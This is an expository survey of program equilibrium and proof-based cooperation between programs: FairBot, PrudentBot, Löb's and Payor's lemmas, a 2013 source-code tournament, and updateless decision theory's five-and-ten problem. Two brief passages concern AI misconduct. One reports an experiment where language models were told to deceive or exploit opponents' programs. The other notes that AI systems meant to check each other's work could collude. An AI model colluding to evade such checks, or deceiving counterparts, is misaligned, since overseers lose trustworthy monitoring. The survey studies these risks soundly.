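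One way to keep programs from simulating each other forever is to give them all the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count, T, as its position in an imaginary repeated game. If T is 0, it chooses its move without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates every program, including itself, at positions 0 to T − 1 and responds to the moves they make. It places a simulated program at an earlier position by removing numbers from the front of the sequence, and the simulated program cannot detect the removal. Every simulation starts at an earlier position than the program that runs it, so the process must end.

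Simulation can still take a very long time. In a three-player game, a program at position T causes 4ᵀ calls, counting its own, which is about a million when T is 10. With ε = 0.05, the average T is 19. The computer would have to store and reuse results to make the simulation practical.

With shared random numbers, these programs can achieve nearly all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, namely any possible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, they achieve less. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can reach all the payoffs in the theorem in this case, and leave open exactly which ones they can reach. The three-player example still works without shared randomness, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the three actions. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*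 extends Oesterheld's method to players with private information, whose programs also decide what to disclose.

### A tournament with visible source code

In 2013, AlexMennen, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, organised a tournament for such programs. Each entry was a function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and received its opponent's source code as input. It played one round against every other entry. An entry that needed its own source code had to be a quine, since the rules banned reading files. The prize was half a bitcoin, then worth about 50 dollars.

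Each program had 10 seconds to answer. If it gave no valid answer, it got the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. These payoffs were meant to remove any reason to crash or to make an opponent crash. The rules also banned copying code from other entrants, so an exact-match CliqueBot would have defected in every round.

There were 21 entries. According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the top three ignored their opponents' source code and acted at random. A participant then ran the tournament another 100 times to reduce the effect of luck, and the order changed:

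| Entry | Method | Score | Mean of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defects at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Acts at random with equal odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Acts at random with equal odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Runs the opponent and tests whether it quines properly | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Runs the opponent and tries to exploit others that do so | 34 | 34.37 |
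| Quinn | Cooperates with constant cooperators; otherwise waits 9 seconds and defects | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three constant cooperators | Always cooperate | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |

The three constant cooperators behaved identically, yet their scores in the single run differed by up to 4 points. The winner finished only 6 points ahead of Quinn.

In the repeated runs, two programs that examined their opponents finished ahead of all the random ones, but largely by defecting. selbram's program defected in every round of the original tournament, and Quinn's cooperated only with the three constant cooperators. These results support a more limited conclusion than that of *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), which takes the tournament as evidence that attempts to analyse source code failed.

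Quinn's delay also exploited the time limit. A program that ran Quinn's program twice used up its 10 seconds and got 0 instead of the 1 it would have got for mutual defection. Quinn got 1 either way, so the trick helped only because the prize depended on rank.

Participants identified several other problems in the discussion afterwards:

- **Random opponents.** Running a random program once reveals little about its next move. It can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match.
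- **Bugs.** One elaborate program replaced Scheme's `eval` command with its own version, which did not accept an optional argument, and so it crashed on any opponent that used `eval`. Another entrant removed most of a program's features at the last minute because of similar trouble. A third entrant noticed before the tournament that their program cooperated with a constant defector and defected against itself, and submitted it anyway.
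- **Wrong expectations.** Several entrants prepared for sophisticated opponents and met mostly simple ones. selbram had expected many more programs that copy their opponent's move, and much more mutual cooperation.
- **Unfamiliar language.** One author of a constant cooperator had tried better strategies in Python but could not write them in Scheme in the time available.

The results are consistent with the theory of program equilibrium. FairBot is a best response to FairBot, but it is not guaranteed to do well in a field of random and constant programs, against which defecting always scores higher. A second tournament in 2014 drew eleven entries. It used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and gave programs a safe built-in way to simulate each other.

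### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write these programs, so experiments no longer depend on volunteers to write them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models understand such code. They asked models whether each of 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced all names in the code with random strings. Models were less accurate on strategies that act at random.

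In the main experiment, two copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that received each other's source code. The programs played ten rounds, and then each model saw its opponent's last program and wrote a new one. Each run repeated this cycle ten times, and each pairing had ten runs. The researchers gave the models one of three goals: maximise their score, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximise it using deception where that helps.

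All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it, but only moderately. The deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

However, the programs soon stopped analysing source code while they ran. They analysed it most in the first version, and later versions relied mainly on the opponent's past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up close to tit for tat. Programs can cooperate this way in a repeated game without access to source code, so the experiment is weak evidence about the one-shot game, where a program has no past moves to respond to.

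Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the types with above-average scores became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, lowering that player's score. In this game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mixture.

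Glass replaces programs with short strategies in English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with a recipient or keeps all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. In a tournament of nine strategies, each played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The winner, Mirror, shares with exactly those recipients that would share with it. It received a share from eight of the nine dictators, compared with five for a strategy that always shares and one for a strategy that always keeps everything. Seven of the nine strategies were conditional, so a strategy that always kept everything had few others to exploit.

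Mirror follows the same rule as the `fairbot` that never finishes against its own copy. When two Mirrors meet, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their strategies, and no finite chain of simulations determines which outcome occurs. The language model's output was that Mirror shares with itself. The model avoids the endless loop because it does not run the strategies, but the outcome depends on its judgement, and it can misread a strategy.

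Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive a probability for every program the opponent might have submitted, instead of the opponent's source code. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more precise information increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when successful programs became more common. They treat this as a risk as well as a benefit, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could use the same information to collude.

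## Cooperation by proofs about source code

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot shares its name with an older program that searches for a proof instead of running its opponent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines the older FairBot as a program that cooperates with a program X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects.

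### Where "this very program" comes from

Suppose Python had a function `proves(x, y)` that returns `True` if PA proves that program x prints `C` on input y. FairBot would then differ from CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, in nothing but its test:

```
s = 'me = "s = %r; exec(s)" % s; print("C" if proves(input(), me) else "D")'; exec(s)
```

The template puts FairBot's own text into `me`, so the statement to prove is about the program that is running. But a search through all proofs never ends if none of them proves the statement. This FairBot could print `C`, but it would run forever when it should print `D`.

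Barasz and colleagues avoid the problem by defining agents as formulas of arithmetic, which are true or false whether or not a computation can establish which. Write X(Y) for the sentence that results from putting Y's Gödel number into the open place of the formula X. X cooperates with Y if X(Y) is true and defects if it is false. FairBot has to be a formula F such that, for every Y, PA proves

> F(Y) ↔ □Y(F)

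F appears on both sides of its definition. Its construction starts with a formula P(z, y), which means that PA proves the sentence obtained by writing z into the open place of formula number y. The diagonal lemma still works when a formula has a second open place, so it gives a formula F(y) that PA proves equivalent to P(⌜F⌝, y). Here ⌜F⌝, the number of F, replaces z and serves as the reference to "this very program".

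The program JustBot shows what goes wrong without this step. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It contains FairBot's text as an ordinary quotation, so it needs no quining, and it does as well as FairBot against any opponent that responds only to behaviour. But it loses to an opponent that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else. JustBot cooperates because it correctly proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, but the opponent defects against JustBot and scores 4, while JustBot scores 0.

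FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This holds if PA is sound, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it.

### Two FairBots

Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, PA proves A ↔ □A, so A is a Henkin sentence, one equivalent to its own provability. PA therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. So two FairBots cooperate.

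The proof is this short because the two players happen to be identical. Now take two FairBots that different people wrote, perhaps in different languages. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A and □A → B, by the definitions of the two programs.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part.
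4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Nothing in these lines depends on how the programs are written, so FairBot doesn't have CliqueBot's problem with formatting.

The programs can even use different proof systems. In one example from Barasz and colleagues, the first FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the second in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but the argument still works because both contain PA. The second FairBot is still a bad program to submit, because its extra axiom is false. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 will always defect, but the false axiom implies that it cooperates, so the second FairBot cooperates with it and gets 0.

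Mutual cooperation is surprising because A ↔ □A, like Henkin's equivalence, does not by itself rule out that A is false and unprovable. But replacing X with A in the ten lines of Löb's argument gives a proof of A. This proof uses only the self-referential sentence L and the fact that a proof of A would lead to A, so it doesn't have to trace one program's search for a proof about the other's search for a proof, and so on.

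Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof and defects by default. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program with these roles reversed, called CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument proves that two CupodBots defect. Few people expect either result. The researchers asked around 100 computer science students and faculty what happens when two programs like FairBot meet, and about 95% predicted that both proof searches would fail. Most of them reasoned that a proof would have to be infinitely long.

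FairBot cooperates with its own copy and CupodBot does not, although CupodBot seems kinder because it never defects against a cooperator. Critch and colleagues conclude that companies and other institutions about to open their internal rules to each other are safer with a policy of cooperating once they have good evidence that the other side will. Barasz and colleagues are more cautious. They think governments and corporations are closer to these programs than individual people are, but don't consider it straightforward to apply the results to them.

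### PrudentBot

Like Oesterheld's program, FairBot cooperates with constant cooperators instead of exploiting them. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. They compare the constant cooperator to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but won't, and observe that nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by going out and spreading it. Their PrudentBot cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

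- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against a constant defector.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The second condition excludes opponents that would cooperate with anyone. With the earlier payoffs, and the row opponent's payoff second, the results are:

| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
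| Constant defector | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

PA is too weak for the second check. Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires proving that FairBot's search fails, meaning that PA has no proof of the false sentence "the constant defector cooperates". An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that PA lacks a proof of some sentence also proves that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 has a short proof because it assumes that PA is consistent. PA proves that the constant defector defects, so it cannot also prove that the constant defector cooperates.

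If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would therefore defect against FairBot and against its own copy. If it used PA+1 for both, it would still defect against a copy, because the second check would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency. The second check therefore needs a stronger system than the first. PA can then verify that FairBot passes the second check, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and the five lines above apply again.

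Programs of this type can provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against constant cooperators only if they refer to a third program, such as PrudentBot's constant defector. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program's action depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent acts toward it, and the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with constant cooperators. PA proves that the opponent cooperates in both cases, so the program acts the same way in both.

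FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that the paper calls modal agents. Their actions depend only on what can be proved about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler agents. An algorithm can work out, without searching for proofs, how any two modal agents will play against each other. No modal agent is best against all others, because for any two that ever behave differently, some third one cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

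### Slepnev's puzzles

Vladimir Slepnev proved that FairBot cooperates with itself. He had come to the idea through two puzzles he posed in *AI cooperation in practice* in 2010, under the name Cousin it. The programs in both puzzles get their own source code by quining.

The first puzzle has only one program. It searches all proofs up to a very large length for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds such a proof. Otherwise, it does the same for 2, then for 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. What does the program return?

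The program returns 1. The code shows that a short enough proof of "this program returns 1" would make it return 1, and Löb's argument uses this to construct a proof that it does. The same argument doesn't work for 2, because the program looks first for a proof that it returns 1. A proof of "this program returns 2" would make it return 2 only if that first search failed, and there is no proof that it fails.

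In the second puzzle, two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that both will do the same thing, and otherwise defects. They may use different proof systems and different limits on proof length. If both find such a proof, both cooperate and so do the same thing. Löb's argument therefore applies again, and both programs do cooperate.

Slepnev's program is also safe against a program that always defects. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that it does the same thing as its opponent, which here means a proof that it defects. In a sound system it can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false, so it defects. If the search had no length limit, "this program defects" would be a Gödel sentence, true but unprovable.

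Slepnev could not use Löb's theorem as it stood because his searches were limited. He rewrote its proof in twelve steps and attached a length limit to each use of "provable", with six limits in all. The first limit needs the most care because it must be at least as large as the proof that mentions it, and a larger limit takes longer to write down. This is a milder form of the regress that a quine has to avoid, and the proof avoids it because even large numbers are short to write, with one billion taking only ten digits.

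### Proofs of limited length

Critch (2016) made this into a general theorem. Let □ₖX mean that X has a proof of at most k characters, and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. Suppose that the system proves, for all k above some value,

> □ₖp[k] → p[k]

Then for every large enough k, p[k] has a proof of at most k characters.

The argument produces a single proof that p[k] holds for all k above some threshold. This proof has a fixed length of N characters. Filling in a particular k turns it into a proof for that k and adds roughly log k characters. For large enough k, the total length, N plus a multiple of log k, is less than k.

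Critch and colleagues apply the theorem to DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot(k) is FairBot with a limit of k characters on its proofs, so it always halts. Let p[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, as the theorem requires. So two DupocBots cooperate when k is large. Likewise, two CupodBots defect when their limit is large.

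The proof-length limit k matters even against simple opponents. CupodBot(10) cooperates with an opponent that always defects, because no proof of the defection fits into 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

In Critch and colleagues' Python code, each program has an attribute `source` that holds a copy of its text, but the listing replaces that copy with three dots and a comment. The text they describe also uses the name `source`, which is defined outside that text. The recursion theorem supplies the omitted text, which contains everything needed to rebuild itself.

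Critch's theorem depends on assumptions about the length of proofs. The proof system must be able to express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and introduce abbreviations. In the 2022 paper, it must also be able to verify its own proofs with short proofs, which adds a length limit to rule 1 for □: if X has a proof of length n, then the statement that X has such a proof must itself have a proof of length proportional to n.

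Duclaux and colleagues replaced this last assumption with a theorem for a specific proof system, showing that the effort of verification grows no faster than the 16th power of n. This bound is much weaker than proportional growth, but it suffices because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is a power of log k. Any fixed power of log k is eventually smaller than k, although (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³².

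That number does not estimate the k at which DupocBots start to cooperate, and nobody has a good estimate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a large enough k exists but do not compute it. Levine lists the size of k as an open problem, and argues that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the result "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, he suggests recording the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate, using a weak proof system.

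Finding a proof takes far more computation than checking one. DupocBot tries all strings in alphabetical order, and with 100 possible characters there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000. Oesterheld, whose own programs simulate their opponents, has raised this objection to proof search. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs start with the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they finish almost at once. This works against an opponent the programmer expected, but proof search was appealing because it could handle unfamiliar ones. Critch and colleagues conjecture that ordinary proof software could make two DupocBots cooperate on a home computer, and leave open how much the two programs could differ.

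### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem proves cooperation with the help of the sentence L, which has nothing to do with the players. In 2022 Critch had asked for a proof of the theorem without such a sentence. A few months later he published a way to do without the theorem instead, using a lemma by James Payor and programs with a slightly different test. The lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* gives the whole proof in six lines, each of which PA proves:

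1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by rules 1 and 2 for □.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by rule 1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so the proof could end there by citing the theorem. Lines 5 and 6 finish it without the theorem, which is possible because the lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem does. The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor rule 3, which lets PA prove that provable statements are provably provable. As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out, the lemma therefore holds in many logics where Löb's theorem doesn't.

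To use the lemma, let E be the statement "all the players cooperate", and let each player's program cooperate if it finds a proof of □E → E. The post interprets □E → E as meaning that the group is trustworthy, in that it will cooperate if it can verify that it will. If □E → E has a proof, all the programs cooperate, so PA proves □(□E → E) → E. By the lemma, PA proves E.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves this for three players, each of whom may use a different extension of PA. By the paper's count, the argument takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 if one has to prove Löb's theorem first. Programs that directly look for a proof that the others cooperate would also succeed, but the proof becomes more deeply nested as the number of players grows.

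The only self-reference left is in the programs. Each program searches for a proof about E, which is a statement about what the programs do, so it needs its own text as well as the others'. Quining supplies that text. For FairBot, the programs' definitions give E ↔ □E, and proving E from this still requires constructing L. Here the definitions give E ↔ □(□E → E), which is already in the form the lemma needs.

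Gödel's and Löb's results are still necessary to show that these programs are safe. If one of them meets a program that always defects, PA proves that E is false, so □E → E is equivalent to the claim that E has no proof, which implies that PA is consistent. The program would therefore cooperate with the defector if PA could prove its own consistency, which only Gödel's second theorem rules out. In general, if one of these programs finds a proof of □E → E, then by Löb's theorem PA also proves E, and if PA is sound, the others cooperate.

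### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot(k) plays CupodBot(k). They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and gave a nearly complete argument for this. The two programs are identical except that C and D are exchanged, so one would expect them to take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, which leaves only the conjectured outcome. The argument is incomplete because exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them in the proof system. If the system represents cooperation and defection differently, a statement about one might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about the other.

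Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap with a system in which the two actions are interchangeable. The system adds to PA two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof always gives another valid proof of the same length, measured in symbols.

DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in that statement, including inside the programs, gives the statement that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot tries to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. So both searches fail for every k, and each program takes its default action: DupocBot defects and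 CupodBot cooperates.

The argument depends on how a statement refers to a program. A Gödel number written in digits contains no action symbols, so exchanging the symbols would not change a reference to CupodBot into a reference to DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to both programs by the same number, together with the two action symbols, whose order indicates which program is meant. The program's code can be computed arithmetically from the number and the order. Exchanging the symbols reverses their order, so the expression then refers to the other program.

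They checked all of this in Lean, a programming language that also verifies proofs. In their Lean code, programs receive their own source code from outside, as in most work on program games, instead of quining. The statement a program searches for uses the marker `.self` for the program itself and `.opp` for its opponent in the current match. The code still includes the diagonal lemma, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem needs it. The code has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by Claude models, and about 96,000 of those lines prove the bound on how much work it takes to verify proofs.

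The library covers twelve programs and settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings. The other nine depend on a harder version of PrudentBot's problem. Suppose a program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it detects by searching for a proof that its opponent is that exact program. This search fails against DupocBot, so the program cooperates. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot(k) needs a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Whether such a proof exists depends on the open question of how many symbols the system needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length n.

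The same question arises for PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for programs that limit proof length, given the right parameters. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that uses one limit k for both of its checks, and they cannot determine whether two copies of it cooperate. For programs with such limits, the only equivalent of the step from PA to PA+1 is to allow the second check longer proofs than the first.

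One of their results corrects an example in the 2022 paper. DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. With a large enough search limit, DIMCID defects against every program. This includes a constant cooperator, a match that Critch and colleagues had set as an easy exercise with mutual cooperation as the answer. A proof that DIMCID defects would also give a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because a conditional with a false first part is true. DIMCID would find that proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

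## Choosing an action by reasoning about one's own code

DIMCID looks for a proof of a single conditional about its own action. A more general agent would prove such a conditional for each of its actions and then take the action with the best result. Slepnev (2010) describes such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He wanted to explain how a deterministic program can consider several actions when its code allows only one.

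### An agent inside a world program

Slepnev's setting consists of two programs that take no input. The first, `agent()`, returns a number that stands for an action. The second, `world()`, is a world program: it computes the outcome for the agent and contains the agent's code as a part. Neither program uses randomness, and the agent has the full text of both. It goes through all proofs up to some maximum length and collects statements of the form

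> if agent() = a, then world() = u

Then it returns the action a with the largest u.

These statements are about the agent's own program, so the agent needs its own text. Fallenstein points out in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that quining provides it. The agent also needs the text of the world program, which contains the agent's text. With the `exec` template, a programmer can store the rest of the world program as a pattern with a hole, and the agent can fill the hole with `me`.

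### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player chooses between taking only the second of two boxes and taking both. The first box holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 into the second box if it expected the player to take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. Let action 1 be taking only the second box and action 2 taking both. Slepnev's world program then amounts to this:

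```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if agent() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction, and the second is the choice. If `agent()` returns 1, both calls equal 1 and the payoff is 1,000,000. If it returns 2, both calls equal 2 and the payoff is 0 + 1,000. Each of these implications has a short proof that doesn't depend on how the agent works. The agent finds both proofs, returns 1 and receives 1,000,000.

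Causal decision theory, the standard theory in academic work, recommends taking both boxes. It holds fixed everything the action does not cause, including the already settled contents of the boxes, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, report that many decision theorists also consider it rational to defect against an exact copy of oneself. They object that this ignores a logical constraint. Neither copy causes the other's action, but one cannot cooperate while the other defects.

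When Slepnev's agent returns 1, the conditional about action 1 has a true first part, so its payoff is real. The conditional about action 2 is true only because its first part is false. Even so, the agent doesn't prove more than one payoff for action 2. Suppose it proved that action 2 yields 1,000 and also that it yields 2,000. PA would then prove that the agent does not take action 2. Since a conditional with a false first part is true, PA would also prove that action 2 yields a billion. The agent would take action 2 to get the billion, contradicting what PA had proved, which cannot happen if PA is sound. This argument requires a length limit high enough for the agent to find the longer proofs too.

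### Finding the agent in the world

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) changes one detail of the world program, making the predictor call `agent2()` instead of `agent()`. The two programs return the same number, but their text may be completely different.

A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested a simpler method of replacing the calls to `agent()` with each possible action in turn, running the world, and choosing the action with the best result. This fails in Nesov's version because it replaces only one of the two relevant calls. The prediction then looks fixed, so taking both boxes seems to be worth $1,000 more. Slepnev's agent can still prove that action 1 implies a payoff of 1,000,000, using a proof that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same number. It never searches the world program for copies of its text. Any proof that links its action to the payoff must cover every place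 where the action matters, however the code there is written.

Soares and Fallenstein consider an alternative to proof search, a diagram of the world in which one point stands for the agent's algorithm and arrows lead from it to everything the algorithm affects. To draw it, someone would first have to recognise the algorithm even in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscure code. Proof search does not need the diagram, but it is still subject to Rice's theorem, and a proof that two programs behave alike may be longer than the agent's length limit. The agent also needs a proof of one definite payoff, and none exists if an opponent copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

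Slepnev's agent uses a version of updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. It evaluates each policy by assuming that its algorithm always follows that policy, and picks the one with the highest expected payoff for the world as a whole. The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't first use its observations to rule out parts of the world. In Newcomb's problem there is nothing to observe, so a policy is a single action.

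Wei Dai's agent uses an unspecified "mathematical intuition module" to work out what each assumption implies. Slepnev replaced this module with a proof search. The wiki page *Ambient decision theory* gives the resulting theory that name and defines it as UDT with first-order logic instead of the module. Nesov chose the word "ambient" because the agent influences the world from every place where its decision has consequences, rather than from one location.

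### The five-and-ten problem

Newcomb's problem is supposed to be hard, but agents of this kind can fail at a trivial one. Suppose an agent may take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars:

```
def world():
    return 5 if agent() == 5 else 10
```

Write A for the number that `agent()` returns and U for the number that `world()` returns. The agent ought to take 10. Let S be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5; if I take 10, I get 0", or

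> (A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

If S is all the agent knows about its options, taking 5 looks better. So suppose the agent takes 5 if PA proves S. PA then proves each of these lines:

1. □S → A = 5, by the agent's code.
2. A = 5 → U = 5, by the world's code.
3. A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0), because A cannot be both 5 and 10.
4. A = 5 → S, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □S → S, from lines 1 and 4.
6. S, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

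PA therefore proves S, and the agent takes 5. The agent has made no logical mistake, and S is true. The proof of S is a spurious proof, meaning that it is valid but the conditional it proves is true only because the agent doesn't take the action the conditional describes.

Given the world's code, S is equivalent to A = 5. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explains that the agent's rule therefore amounts to "if I can prove that I will take 5, then I'll take 5". Two FairBots cooperate for the same reason.

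Line 1 needs the most scrutiny. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses "S is provable" with "the agent finds a proof of S", and that an agent programmed to look for S in particular isn't maximising anything. This is a fair criticism of the simplest version. Let T be the opposite statement, "if I take 10, I get 10; if I take 5, I get 0". If an agent acted on any proof of T, the same six lines would prove that it takes 10. If an agent considers both statements and acts on whichever proof it finds first, PA can prove line 1 only if it can prove that a proof of S would come before any competing proof. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) concludes that an agent's knowledge of its own search order is the dangerous kind of self-knowledge.

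Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, constructs an agent that receives a proof from a separate program, Q, and isn't looking for any particular statement. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem by its own means. Slepnev's first attempt at writing this down failed because a proof about what the agent does when it receives that same proof would have to contain itself, which is the regress that quines avoid. He therefore had the proof refer to itself as "the output of Q", and used quining to let Q and the statement it proves refer to each other.

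Q searches for a proof of the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5". If Q finds one, the agent takes 5, which makes both halves of the statement true. By Löb's theorem, Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes 5 despite having checked the proof correctly.

Q was designed to mislead the agent, but Slepnev shows that a harmless-looking design can also mislead it. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays out 10. The genuine proof about taking 10 must include this calculation, while the spurious proof can omit it and may be much shorter. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious proof first. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, taking 5 would be correct, but the agent might still choose it because of a spurious proof.

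### Conditionals with an impossible first part

These failures all come from the meaning of "if" in logic, where a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If the code rules out taking 10, then A = 10 → U = u is true for every u, so it gives no information about what taking 10 is worth.

Although "if I took 10, I would get 10" seems to mean something more in ordinary English, the orthodox theory of such sentences also makes them true whenever their first part is impossible, as Williamson explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. One of his examples is "if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is". Whales could not have been fish, so the theory makes this sentence true, but it also makes it true that their behaviour would be just the same. The actions a deterministic program doesn't take are impossible in this strict sense, so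 the theory gives the agent no basis for comparing its actions.

Jenny, another philosopher, rejects the orthodox theory because of how mathematicians use such conditionals. Textbooks on computability cover what else we could solve if we could solve a given problem, and the answers are informative even when no program can solve that problem. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal account of these conditionals that an agent could use to make decisions.

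One way to avoid this problem is to compare an action's payoff with a fixed threshold instead of with the payoffs of other actions. Fallenstein considers an agent that takes an action once it has proved that the action yields at least 7. If PA is sound, the action will yield at least 7, because the agent relies only on a conditional about the action it does take. It therefore cannot take 5 in the five-and-ten problem because of such a proof. But someone has to choose the threshold. If the agent instead has a default action, and departs from it only when it can prove that another action yields more, it can fail as before. With 10 as the default, it could prove that taking 5 yields 5 and that taking 10 yields 1, and then take 5.

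### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a different remedy in 2011: "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds this into an agent with three steps:

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, find a number u for each action a such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Take the action with the largest u.

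Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". Like the contrarian program, the agent does the opposite of any prediction about itself that it can find. The halting oracle tells it whether a given statement has a proof, so it doesn't search forever for proofs that don't exist.

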